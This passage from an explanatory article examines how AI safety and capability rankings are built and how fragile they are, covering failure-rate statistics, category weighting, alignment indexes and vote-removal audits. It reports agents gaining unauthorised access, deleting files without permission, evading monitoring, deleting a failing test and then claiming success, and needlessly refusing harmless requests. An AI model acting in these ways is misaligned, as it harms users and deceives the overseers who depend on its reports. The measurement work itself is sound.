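| 95% upper bound | 0.60% | 0.095% | B |

The order switches at about 0.11 added failures and 0.11 added successes.

The Jeffreys prior is less neutral than it sounds, because its average failure rate before any trials is 50%. If earlier models failed about once in 10,000 trials, a prior worth half a failure in 5,000 trials fits that experience better. With this prior, A leads again, with an estimated failure rate of 0.009% against B's 0.015%. A has had few trials, so its estimate stays close to the average for earlier models, while B's record is worse than that average. A leads under any prior worth half a failure whose average failure rate is below one in 3,500.

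Neither order has much support. If both models had the same failure rate, the single failure would fall among B's trials ten times out of eleven, because B had more of them. Even under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that B is safer is only 62%. The best response is to test A further. A would overtake B after 1,667 clean trials under the Jeffreys prior, or after about 3,160 if the models are ranked by upper bound.

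The upper bound is the better measure for deciding whether to approve a model, because it needs no prior and a short record does not make a model look safer. Someone who has to pick one of the two models today, and has good data on earlier models, would do better with an estimate based on those data.

### How rare serious failures are

Anthropic reports finding three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one per 47,000. A model with this failure rate would complete 500 trials without a failure 99% of the time. Other serious failures are far more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real coding sessions and reports severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in around 2%. At that rate, 500 trials would contain about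 ten failures of each kind, but distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate would still take about 1,100 trials per model.

The count also depends on the detector. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which raised the total by a third. False alarms distort a ranking even more. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of sessions and the true failure rate is 0.01%, about 98% of the flags are false, and the ranking mostly measures which models trigger false alarms.

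### Counting runs or counting requests

Repeating a test adds less information than the number of runs suggests. On 3 December 2026 Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents, described in the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. Each model ran every request five times in a sandbox without network access, and other models graded whether it had helped with the request.

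On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines had the lowest rate, 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%. If its five runs on each request were independent, it would have helped at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, because it tended to give the same response each time. Under the standard assumption that the chance of helping follows a beta distribution across requests, its 3,675 runs give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

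Counting harmful responses per attempt or per request can also change which model ranks as safer. Suppose one model always helps with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while a second has a 5% chance of helping each time it receives any harmful request. On a single attempt, the second model is safer because it helps 5% of the time rather than 10%. If each request is tried five times, the second model helps at least once with about 23% of requests, while the first still helps with 10%. Attackers can try again, so the five-attempt rate is the better guide to deliberate misuse. The single-attempt rate suits settings where each request is made only once.

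Arena also had to decide what counts as helping. According to 凤凰网科技, the model used a tool before refusing in 29.5% of cases. Some of those tool uses may have been harmless, such as listing a folder. Counting all these cases as failures would raise the average failure rate from 15% to 40% or more.

### One bad category

Suppose model C fails 1%, 1% and 10% of the time in three categories of harm, and model D fails 5% of the time in each. C is safer by mean failure rate (4% against 5%), but D is safer by worst category (5% against 10%).

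With weights, C leads as long as the third category has less than four ninths of the total. If requests in all three categories are equally common, this means that D is safer once a failure in the third does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a failure in either of the others. More generally, the expected harm from model $i$ is

$$H_i = \sum_c u_c\, v_c\, f_{ic}$$

where $u_c$ is how often requests of type $c$ arrive, $v_c$ is the harm done by one failure and $f_{ic}$ is the model's failure rate. The first term differs between users and can be measured. The second is a value judgment, and for the worst harms people's estimates differ by far more than a factor of 1.6.

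The geometric mean works well for forecasting errors but is dangerous here. With it, C scores 2.2% and D scores 5%, because a high failure rate in one category raises the geometric mean less than it raises the plain mean. A model with no failures in one category would get a perfect overall score, however often it failed in the others.

Ranking by worst category also penalizes models for bad luck. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten categories and each has 100 trials, its worst observed rate will average about 8.6%. Splitting the same trials into more categories raises this average. A fair comparison therefore needs the same categories and equal numbers of trials for every model, and an upper bound on each category's failure rate is safer to use than the raw rate.

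The mix of requests affects a safety ranking even when nobody sets weights. In Arena's safety ranking, the models helped with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Adding fraud requests would therefore make the average model look less safe, and the models that help with fraud most often would lose the most places.

### When refusing everything looks safe

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so most test builders add harmless ones. The Safety Index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

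How much to penalize needless refusals is another arbitrary choice. Suppose model E refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model F scores 95% on both. E ranks higher if only refusals of harmful requests count, but averaging the two percentages puts F ahead, 95 to 89.5.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, E helps with 10 harmful ones and refuses 199,800 harmless ones. F helps with 50 and refuses 49,950. Choosing E prevents 40 harmful answers but adds 149,850 needless refusals, or about 3,700 for each harmful answer prevented. That is worthwhile if the harmful answers help with biological weapons, but not if they are insults. Averaging the two percentages equally treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 999 needless refusals. Few people who choose a simple average would know they had chosen this number, which changes with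 the share of harmful requests.

### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index is based on ordinary work rather than dangerous requests. At its launch on 8 October 2026, it compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Its signals include unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's changelog. Arena says leading models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that never took place. It lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that alignment has improved across generations.

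Real sessions have a clear advantage over staged ones because the agent has no test to recognise and the mix of tasks is what users actually bring. Their weakness is that they provide few cases of rare failures. Spread evenly, 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. A failure that occurs in 2% of sessions would then have a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way, and two models near that level would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be told apart. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of sessions, a typical model would have three cases and an interval from 0.02% to 0.26%. More sessions exist, as Arena counted 128,244 in one week of its agent mode, the source of the Agent Arena ranking.

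The changelog entry gives neither weights nor a score for each signal, so readers can't tell whether the three leaders would keep their places under another weighting. In an invented example, one agent takes unauthorised actions in 0.5% of sessions and falsely reports success in 6%, while another has rates of 1% and 5%. Adding the rates favours the second agent, 6.0 to 6.5. If an unauthorised action counts more than twice as much as a false report, the first agent is safer. Many users would give unauthorised actions far more weight than that, because they can check a false report but may not be able to recover a deleted file. The order holds under every choice of weights only if one agent is better on every signal.

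Arena keeps its Alignment Index separate from its rankings of how well agents work, and the two can differ a lot. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,380 points, but GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th with 1,241 and Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. Models added since the Alignment Index appeared explain only part of the difference, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already on the site and also ranked above GPT-6.1 Sol on coding.

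The coding ranking uses signals such as task completion and users' praise, which could reward some of the behaviour that the Alignment Index penalises. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then reported the tests as converted. A user who didn't check might well have praised the agent.

### How other safety rankings combine their results

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each response from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, and the ranking orders models by the share of scenarios they passed. The categories therefore count in proportion to their size:

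| Category | Scenarios | Share of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | 239 | 26% |
| Honesty | 217 | 24% |
| Scheming | 166 | 18% |
| Safety | 104 | 12% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | 103 | 11% |
| Robustness (resisting adversarial attacks) | 75 | 8% |

Robustness has the least weight of the six categories, although it was the weakest for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Equal weights would double its influence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads Claude 4.5 Opus by 90.0% to 89.9%, a difference of about one scenario. If Opus were just over one percentage point better on robustness and trailed by the same small amount in each of the other five categories, equal weights would put it first. The paper's main text reports no test of other weights. Its pairwise comparisons found significant differences in 216 of the 276 pairs of models, but not in the other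 60.

Using a pass mark also affects the order. Grok 4.1 is eighth by pass rate but would be 11th by mean score, behind Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. A score of 1 means the model failed in exactly the way the scenario was testing for, but a pass rate treats it the same as a borderline 3, which loses important information for a safety ranking. Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* presents the results online with both pass rates and mean scores.

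A fixed pass mark makes the choice of judge matter more, too. On about 450 transcripts, Opus 4.5 gave a mean score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, though the two largely agreed on which responses were better. A harsher judge would turn many 4s into failures, which would hurt a model with mostly 4s much more than one with mostly 5s. Prolific decided against correcting for a possible bias of 0.01 points towards Claude models, partly because the correction would have turned every score of exactly 4 into a failure.

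The weights may matter less because models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A single factor explained 60% of the variation. This agreement makes a ranking more stable, as it does with collections of capability tests. But the factor had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index, so about half of what it measures may be general ability. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the factor, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may need separate training. The loading was only −0.11, which is weak evidence for this in a sample of 24 models.

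*Scores with unequal spread.* EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index based partly on the requirements of the EU AI Act. In April 2026 its totals matched a plain mean of four scores, but one of the four ran from 0 to 95 among the listed models, while the others spanned 40 points at most. That score largely decided the order:

| Model | Wide-ranging score | Other three scores | Published total | Mean without the wide-ranging score |
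|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen model, second | 94 | 69, 100, 83 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, third | 79 | 79, 100, 79 | 84 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, fourth | 95 | 68, 97, 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5-Codex, seventh | 2 | 76, 100, 78 | 64 | 85 |

GPT-5.2 moves above the Qwen model if the score with the wide range is excluded, or if models are ranked by their worst score. By June, the totals in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* matched a mean of three scores, none with such a wide range. DeepSeek V3.2 was then seventh with 73, down from fourth. The list of models and some of DeepSeek's individual scores had also changed, so the drop is poor evidence that it had become less safe.

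*Frequency and severity.* Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* ranks agents that handle airline customers' requests. The published numbers fit

$$\text{safety} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - H)$$

where $C$ is the share of constraints the agent respected and $H$ is higher when its violations were milder. The second term is therefore frequency times severity, a simple version of expected harm. The agent with the best compliance, 95%, comes third behind two with 94%. It broke the rules less often, but its violations were about 50% more severe, and anything above 20% was enough to cost it first place.

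*ODCV-Bench* puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target in 40 scenarios. It reports the misalignment rate (the share of scenarios with a severity of at least 3 out of 5) separately from the average severity. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent with a severity of 2 in every scenario has a misalignment rate of 0% and an average of 2, while one with a severity of 5 in a fifth of the scenarios and 0 in the rest has a rate of 20% and an average of 1.

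*Plain and weighted averages.* The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ranks models by average score on its dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, a separate Risk Index covers six tests for high-risk behaviour. When scores are averaged, one large lead can outweigh several small deficits, as with models P and Q.

Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, leave the weighting to the models, which judge each other on a value such as kindness. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of its trust that judge $i$ gives to model $j$, the scores $t$ satisfy

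$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\, T_{ij}$$

so a judge with a high score has more influence. The builder doesn't have to choose the judges' weights, but still chooses the pool. If most of its models share one developer's idea of kindness, a model with a different idea will score badly.

### One score, a profile or pass marks

The case for a single safety score is practical. A buyer comparing 30 models can't study 37 behaviours for each, and a regulator with a small staff needs some way to decide which models to examine first. Without an official summary, people make their own, often from whichever number a developer advertises. A developer with 17 separate results can quote the best one, which is harder to do when the publisher has already combined them into one score.

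An average lets good results in one area offset bad ones in another, but few people would accept better privacy protection as compensation for help with chemical weapons. A profile avoids this by showing each result separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does so with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. For Gemini 4 Neon, it reports a 5.7% chance that a single attack breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, a 6.2% chance for biological misuse, and cheating in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Readers still have to deal with gaps in the profiles, because the misuse tests cover 54 models and the cheating test covers only 20.

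A profile is the most useful format for someone who knows how a model will be used. A hospital can put its own request rates and costs into the formula for expected harm, and will probably give privacy more weight than a games company would. Developers also need profiles to find out what to fix. Claude 4.5 Sonnet led Petrova and Burden's ranking with a mean score of 4.66, but it scored only 4.03 on robustness, compared with 4.88 on safety.

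Pass marks suit decisions with two outcomes, such as whether to allow a release. Each category has its own limit, and a good result in one category can't make up for missing the limit in another. Applying the limits to upper bounds also accounts for short test records. With a limit of 0.1%, model B passes despite its one failure, because its upper bound is 0.095%. Model A's upper bound is above the limit, so it needs more testing.

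Such a rule will reject many good models if the tests are too small. Under a limit of 0.1% with 5,000 trials, a model may fail once but not twice. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 29% of the time. With 20,000 trials, it could fail up to 12 times and would pass 79% of the time. Requiring a model to meet many limits makes the problem worse. If a safe model has a 5% chance of missing each of 17 independent limits through bad luck, it has a 58% chance of missing at least one. A regulator should therefore reserve strict limits for a few severe harms and require enough trials for each.

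For most buyers, it works best to set limits on the harms that no other quality can offset, then rank the remaining models by a single score. The limits need justification because they can change which model wins. A limit of 5% in each category excludes model C, so D ranks first, but with a limit of 10% both qualify and C ranks first because its mean is lower.

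## Checking how easily a ranking changes

Anyone with access to the votes can delete or change a few of them and fit the ratings again to see whether a handful of odd votes decided first place. They can also keep every vote and fit the ratings under each defensible combination of settings to see whether another choice, such as a different tie rule, would have put a different model first. A confidence interval does not show either of these things.

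### Finding the votes that decide first place

An auditor can't try every small set of votes, because 57,477 votes already contain about 1.65 billion pairs. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a shortcut that picks out one promising set and then tests it exactly. For a model $i$ that leads model $j$, the method works like this:

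1. Fit Bradley-Terry ratings to all the votes.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between $i$ and $j$ would change without it.
3. Pick the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a fixed share of the total.
4. Delete those votes, fit the ratings again and see whether $j$ now leads.

To test a top five, the method checks pairs of models with one inside the five and one outside. It starts with the closest pair and stops when it finds a pair that switches order.

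The second step makes the method fast, because it needs no new fit. With ratings in log-odds, deleting a vote between models $a$ and $b$ changes the gap by about

$$-(y - p)\,(e_i - e_j)^\top H^{-1} (e_a - e_b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if $a$ won and 0 if it lost, $p$ is the fitted probability that $a$ wins, and $e_i$ is the column vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $H$ measures how much information all the votes provide about each rating.

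The factor $y - p$ measures how surprising the result is, so upsets have the most influence. Suppose a model has fought $m$ battles, mostly against opponents near its own strength. Deleting one of its losses raises its rating by roughly $695\,p/m$ points, where $p$ is its predicted chance of winning that battle. With 3,000 battles, deleting a loss to an equal opponent adds about 0.12 points, while deleting a loss to a model it should beat 95% of the time adds about 0.22.

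The new fit in the last step guards against errors in these estimates, so when Huang and colleagues report that removing certain votes changes the leader, they have confirmed it. The search can still miss cases where several votes matter together but none stands out alone. If it finds nothing, the ranking may be robust or the search may have missed such a case. The check takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

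These are the numbers of votes that were enough to change the top model:

| Source of votes | Total votes | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, machine judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
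| MT-bench, machine judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Fragile first places are not peculiar to AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in the NBA's historical records.

Deleting the two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places in the Chatbot Arena ranking. In both votes, the same version had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ projects to put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The other version probably had some odd losses too, so permanently deleting only these two as errors would bias the ranking in favour of the version that lost them.

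In the same data, one vote was also enough to change which models were in the top ten, and the same was true of the top 20. Changing the top three took 29 votes. Rankings based on machine judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes.

### Reading the percentages

Measuring deleted votes as a share of all votes exaggerates how fragile a large pool's ranking is, because most of the votes are between other models and provide little information about the two leaders. The Chatbot Arena data cover 64 models, while MT-bench covers only six. The average model appears in about 1,800 battles in the Chatbot Arena data and about 1,100 in the human-judged version of MT-bench. The deleted votes equal 0.1% of that average for Chatbot Arena and 8% for MT-bench. On this measure, the difference between the two sources falls from a factor of nearly 800 to about 75, which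 is still large.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert voters and 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from a simpler cause, the size of the lead. They did show that the lead matters a great deal. When they removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required 38 deletions instead of 2. When they removed the second to fifth models, it required 63.

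Another of their experiments shows how close the top two models were in Chatbot Arena's human votes. They deleted a random 1% of the votes from each dataset, 100 times. The leader changed in 23 of the runs on these human votes and in none of the runs on the other datasets. Randomly deleting a share $\alpha$ of the votes typically moves the gap between two models by $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ standard errors, or a tenth of a standard error at 1%. For that to change the leader in 23% of runs, the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. When they deleted 0.1% of the votes, the leader kept its place in 97% of runs, which implies nearly the same lead (0.06).

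A lead of 0.07 standard errors gives about 53% confidence that the leader is the stronger model. The most striking number in the table therefore comes from a ranking whose first place was close to a coin toss, which an ordinary confidence interval would also have shown. The other rows are more informative because the leader kept first place after every random deletion but lost it after a small, deliberately chosen one.

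The formula for a single vote gives a quick estimate of how many deletions would change a large current ranking. Removing an ordinary loss raises the rating of a model with $m$ battles by about $347/m$ points, so closing a gap of $g$ points takes about $g\,m/347$ deletions. On Arena's November 2026 list, the leader was 7 points ahead. If the runner-up had an average number of battles, 43,000, deleting about 870 of its losses would tie it with the leader. That is 2% of its own battles and 0.009% of all the votes on the site. Fewer deletions would be needed if the deleted losses were upsets, in which the runner-up lost to a lower-rated model.

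### Adding votes, reversing them and removing a model

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the method to other changes, using the same estimates of influence to choose which votes to delete or reverse and which new votes to add. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it usually has about twice the effect of deleting the vote. They changed the leader with 5 deletions or 3 reversals on the Chatbot Arena votes, but needed 92 deletions or 46 reversals on MT-bench.

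Their deletion counts are often higher than those of Huang and colleagues: 5 against 2 on Chatbot Arena, 50 against 28 on Vision Arena and 179 against 18 on WebDev Arena. Both teams confirmed their results with a new fit, so the lower count is the better guide in each case. Each count is an upper limit on the number of votes that must be deleted to change the ranking, since a more thorough search might find a smaller set of votes.

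In one version of the test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues added votes by choosing which two models met and always counting the higher-rated model as the winner. Nine such votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. A win that the ratings already predict still raises the winner's rating a little, so a few extra battles against lower-rated models can move the runner-up into first place. When two models are this close, a site's choice of pairings can decide which one ranks first, even if every result goes as expected.

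They also tested how many changes would produce convincing evidence for the opposite order at one boundary in each ranking. The lower model's whole confidence interval had to end up above its rival's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. At Chatbot Arena's boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19. At WebDev Arena's boundary between 12th and 13th place, it rose from 3 to 342, over 3% of the votes.

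Finally, the framework removes a model and all its battles, as happens when a site drops a retired system from the fit. Removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data took away 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining 63 models, one of them by ten places. Kendall's correlation changed by only 0.03, which means that about 29 of the 1,953 pairs changed order, so most of the models that moved must have moved by a place or two. On MT-bench, removing a model took away 30% of the votes and changed no ranks. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well its battles connected it to the rest of the pool, which is another reason to keep old battles in the fit when a model leaves a site.

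### Worst-case removal is not random error

One objection to these audits is that votes are not lost in the most damaging way possible in practice. Accidents and sampling error affect votes more or less at random, and random deletion left nearly all of the leaders in place. On this view, a search for the two most damaging votes to remove out of 57,477 is no guide to how far to trust the ranking.

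A statistically significant lead can still be reversed by deleting a small share of the votes, if the deleted votes are chosen to do the most damage. Suppose two models meet in a million battles and one wins 50.1% of them, or 501,000 to 499,000. The standard error of its win rate is 0.05 percentage points, so its lead is two standard errors from even and most analysts would call it statistically significant. Deleting 2,001 of its wins, about 0.2% of the votes, puts the other model ahead. With 100 million battles and the same win rate, the lead would be 20 standard errors from even, far too large to attribute to chance, but deleting about 0.2% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, would still reverse it.

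The share stays the same because it depends on the size of the lead, not on how precisely anyone has measured it. If a vote for the first model counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, the average vote is 0.002 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. Their ratio, 0.002, is the share of votes that must be removed. More votes shrink the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of votes, but they do not shrink this ratio.

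Both audits build on a method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. That paper gives the same explanation for statistical estimates in general. An estimate is sensitive to small deletions when its signal-to-noise ratio is low, where the signal is the size of the effect and the noise is the spread of the individual data points. This sensitivity can occur even when standard errors are small, and it does not disappear in large samples. It also does not require a wrong model or extreme outliers. In the example of the million votes, the ranking could be sensitive even if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right and every voter were honest.

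Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed whether the estimated effect on profit was positive or negative. Some other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. They advise treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it.

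That advice suits rankings of AI models. Visitors who vote on a public website are not a random sample of the models' future users, and next year's visitors will differ from this year's. The site also removes some votes deliberately. Arena's filter for repeated prompts, for example, removed about 10% of them. Such changes are neither random nor worst-case. A lead that survives removing the worst-case 2% of votes has a good chance of surviving them, but a lead that depends on 0.01% of votes might not.

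A confidence interval and a removal test therefore measure different things, and a reader needs both. If the interval for the gap between two models includes zero, the votes have not established which model is stronger. If it excludes zero but deleting a tiny share of the relevant votes reverses the order, these voters probably do prefer the leader, but so slightly that other voters could easily disagree. In the million-vote example, 50.1% of the votes corresponds to a gap of 0.7 rating points, which is too small to justify paying a higher price.

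For two models with long records, the removal test adds little to the rating gap, since the share of a model's own battles that must be removed is roughly the gap divided by 347. The test is more useful where that rule fails, such as when a model has few battles or only a few votes link two parts of the pool. It also identifies the decisive votes so that someone can read them. To make rankings less fragile, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate the models better, and finding more careful voters. Choosing prompts this way also changes what the ranking measures, because a set of hard prompts no longer represents everyday use.

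### Keeping the votes and varying the choices

Deleting votes can't show what would have happened under another tie rule or prior. For that, an auditor leaves the data alone and does the following:

1. List the defensible options at every step: which votes to include, how to weight them, how to count ties, which prior and which rating method. Write the list before seeing any results, and leave out options that conflict with the ranking's stated purpose.
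2. Compute the ranking under every combination. Two tie rules, three priors, two weightings and two filters make 24 fits.
3. Report how often each model leads, by how much, and its best and worst rank.
4. For each choice, compare combinations that differ only in that choice, and count how often the leader changes.

The second step matters because checking one choice at a time can miss a rank flip. Take two models that have both fought the same opponent, rated zero. U has 19 wins, 5 losses and 16 ties. V has 453 wins, 147 losses and 400 ties, so both tie 40% of the time. The auditor considers two tie rules and two priors, none or a normal prior centred on the opponent with a standard deviation of 174 points:

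| Ties | Prior | U | V | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | None | 127 | 110 | U by 17 |
| Half a win each | 174 points | 114 | 109 | U by 5 |
| Discarded | None | 232 | 196 | U by 36 |
| Discarded | 174 points | 188 | 194 | V by 6 |

Changing either setting alone from the first row leaves U in front, and discarding ties doubles its lead, but V leads when both settings change. Discarding ties leaves U with only 24 battles and a more extreme record, so the prior lowers its rating by 44 points instead of 13. The auditor would report that U leads in three of the four combinations, that the prior affects the order only if ties are discarded, and that the tie rule affects it only if there is a prior. Collecting another few hundred battles for U would be more useful than debating either setting.

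*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) applies the same audit design to test scores, but varies how the tests are run rather than how a rating method treats the results. Twelve models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the answer options, the format of the prompt, and the scoring method. Scoring used either the answer the model wrote or the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

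Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, and eight reached the top three. The margins are more reassuring than these counts. Two models won 24 of the 26 set-ups between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won once each, by one question and by three. An audit should report the margins because counting only the different winners treats these narrow wins like the large ones.

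The audit also shows that the scoring method matters most. With the other settings at their reference values, the models' answers to 60% of the questions, on average, stayed correct whatever the order of the options. This share was 40% across prompt formats and only 31% across scoring methods. Evaluators often fix the order of the options but leave the scoring method unstated, though these results suggest that the scoring method should take priority.

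The share of set-ups in which a model leads depends on which set-ups the study includes, so it is not the probability that the model is best. Of the 26 set-ups, 24 use written answers and only two use probabilities. A model that led only under probability scoring would lead in at most two of the 26, or 8%, but it could lead in half if the list had equal numbers of each. It is safer to report the results separately for each option of the choices that matter most.

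The other feature is what counts as a "defensible" set-up. The top model under the reference set-up, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the set-up. Guessing among four options would earn 25%. Since the model can answer nearly 90% of the questions, a score so close to guessing suggests that the set-up fails to capture what the model knows. Parupudi counts every set-up as defensible because evaluators use all of them in practice. A stricter auditor could drop any set-up under which strong models score near chance, provided the auditor writes the rule down in advance and applies it to every model.

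An auditor also has to apply each option to every model in the pool. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks models by how consistently they infer the structure of a prompt, and checks that ranking. Some prompts had been measured more than once, and two rules for handling the repeats were reasonable. The first comparison of the rules replaced a single row of the table and found that they agreed on seven of the eight models. Applying each rule to every model changed one of the study's written conclusions.

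Reporting choices belong on the list too. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), raising the level of the rank intervals from 80% to 99% expanded the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, from 13 models to 29.

### How much the rating method matters

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four rating methods on the same votes: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko, and a Markov chain in which imaginary walkers move between models and tend to stay with the winners. They used 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model, and for contrast SLAM, a controlled comparison of 11 models with 2,858 battles and just over 500 per model.

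The methods agreed closely on the balanced data and much less on the uneven data:

| Pair of methods | Rank correlation, Chatbot Arena | Rank correlation, SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elo and Bradley-Terry | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Elo and Glicko | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Bradley-Terry and Glicko | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Bradley-Terry and Markov chain | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Elo and Markov chain | 0.74 | 0.89 |

When two rankings of 57 models have a correlation of 0.81, a model's position typically differs by about ten places between them. Even at 0.94, the difference is about six places. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.95 means a difference of about one place. The choice of rating method therefore matters a lot when some models have fought 30 times as many battles as others, but little when the schedule is even.

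The study is less clear about which method to prefer. Bradley-Terry best preserved transitive results. On Chatbot Arena, when one model had beaten a second and the second had beaten a third, Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, against 68% for Elo and 57% for Glicko. But Elo and Glicko predicted held-out Chatbot Arena battles better, scoring 0.90 and 0.88 (1 is perfect) against 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. On SLAM, all four methods scored 0.87 or 0.88 for prediction.

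Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. They argue that Bradley-Terry overrates models with lopsided records, citing GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That explanation is doubtful because nearly 4,000 losses are not a rare event, and a Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty reproduces each model's total wins on the votes it uses. The low score may have another cause and is weak evidence for switching methods.

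The study also advises against Elo because two runs, each averaging 10,000 vote orders, ranked two models in different orders. With a step size of 25, the gap between two such averages should have a typical error of about 0.7 points. The two models were therefore probably within a point or two of each other, and the change in order reflects their closeness more than a flaw in Elo. The study's finding that Elo's predictions vary a lot with the step size is a better reason for caution.

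Other comparisons found that the method had almost no effect. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models by the data dashboards they build, got the same order from Bradley-Terry, plain win rates and the Thurstone-Mosteller method, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. Changing the data had more effect. Leaving out one topic at a time moved some models by up to two places, and rankings from random sets of 25 tasks had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.81 with the full ranking.

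Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, reported a similar result from simulations. They created 50 items with a known true order and compared every pair once, with a chosen amount of noise. They then ranked the items by Bradley-Terry, by the Borda count and by Rank Centrality, another method based on a random walk between items. To measure the quality of the comparisons, they counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fewer the cycles, the closer the rankings came to the true order. At any level of quality, the three methods were almost equally accurate.

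This supports the view that the quality of the data can matter more than the rating method, but only for balanced data. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry and the Borda count must produce the same order, for the reason given in the discussion of benchmarks. In the simulation, therefore, only Rank Centrality could have differed. DashArena is nearly balanced. Its eight models form 28 pairs, which would give 3,360 comparisons on 120 tasks, and it has 3,325. Pokharel and colleagues also drew their comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model, so one number per item was enough to predict them. Daynauth and colleagues found the large differences in real votes on an uneven schedule, which meet neither condition.

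Anyone who can still decide how to collect the votes should therefore work on an even schedule first, because it makes the later choice of method much less important. In the simulations, the amount of data also mattered, separately from its quality. At a moderate level of consistency, two independent runs had a correlation of about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100 items, where each item took part in five times as many comparisons.

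### When a choice can cause a rank flip

All these results follow from one condition. Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points. Switching from one option to another changes A's rating by $\delta_A$ and B's by $\delta_B$. B overtakes A exactly when

$$\delta_B - \delta_A > g$$

The shift between the two models has to exceed the gap between them.

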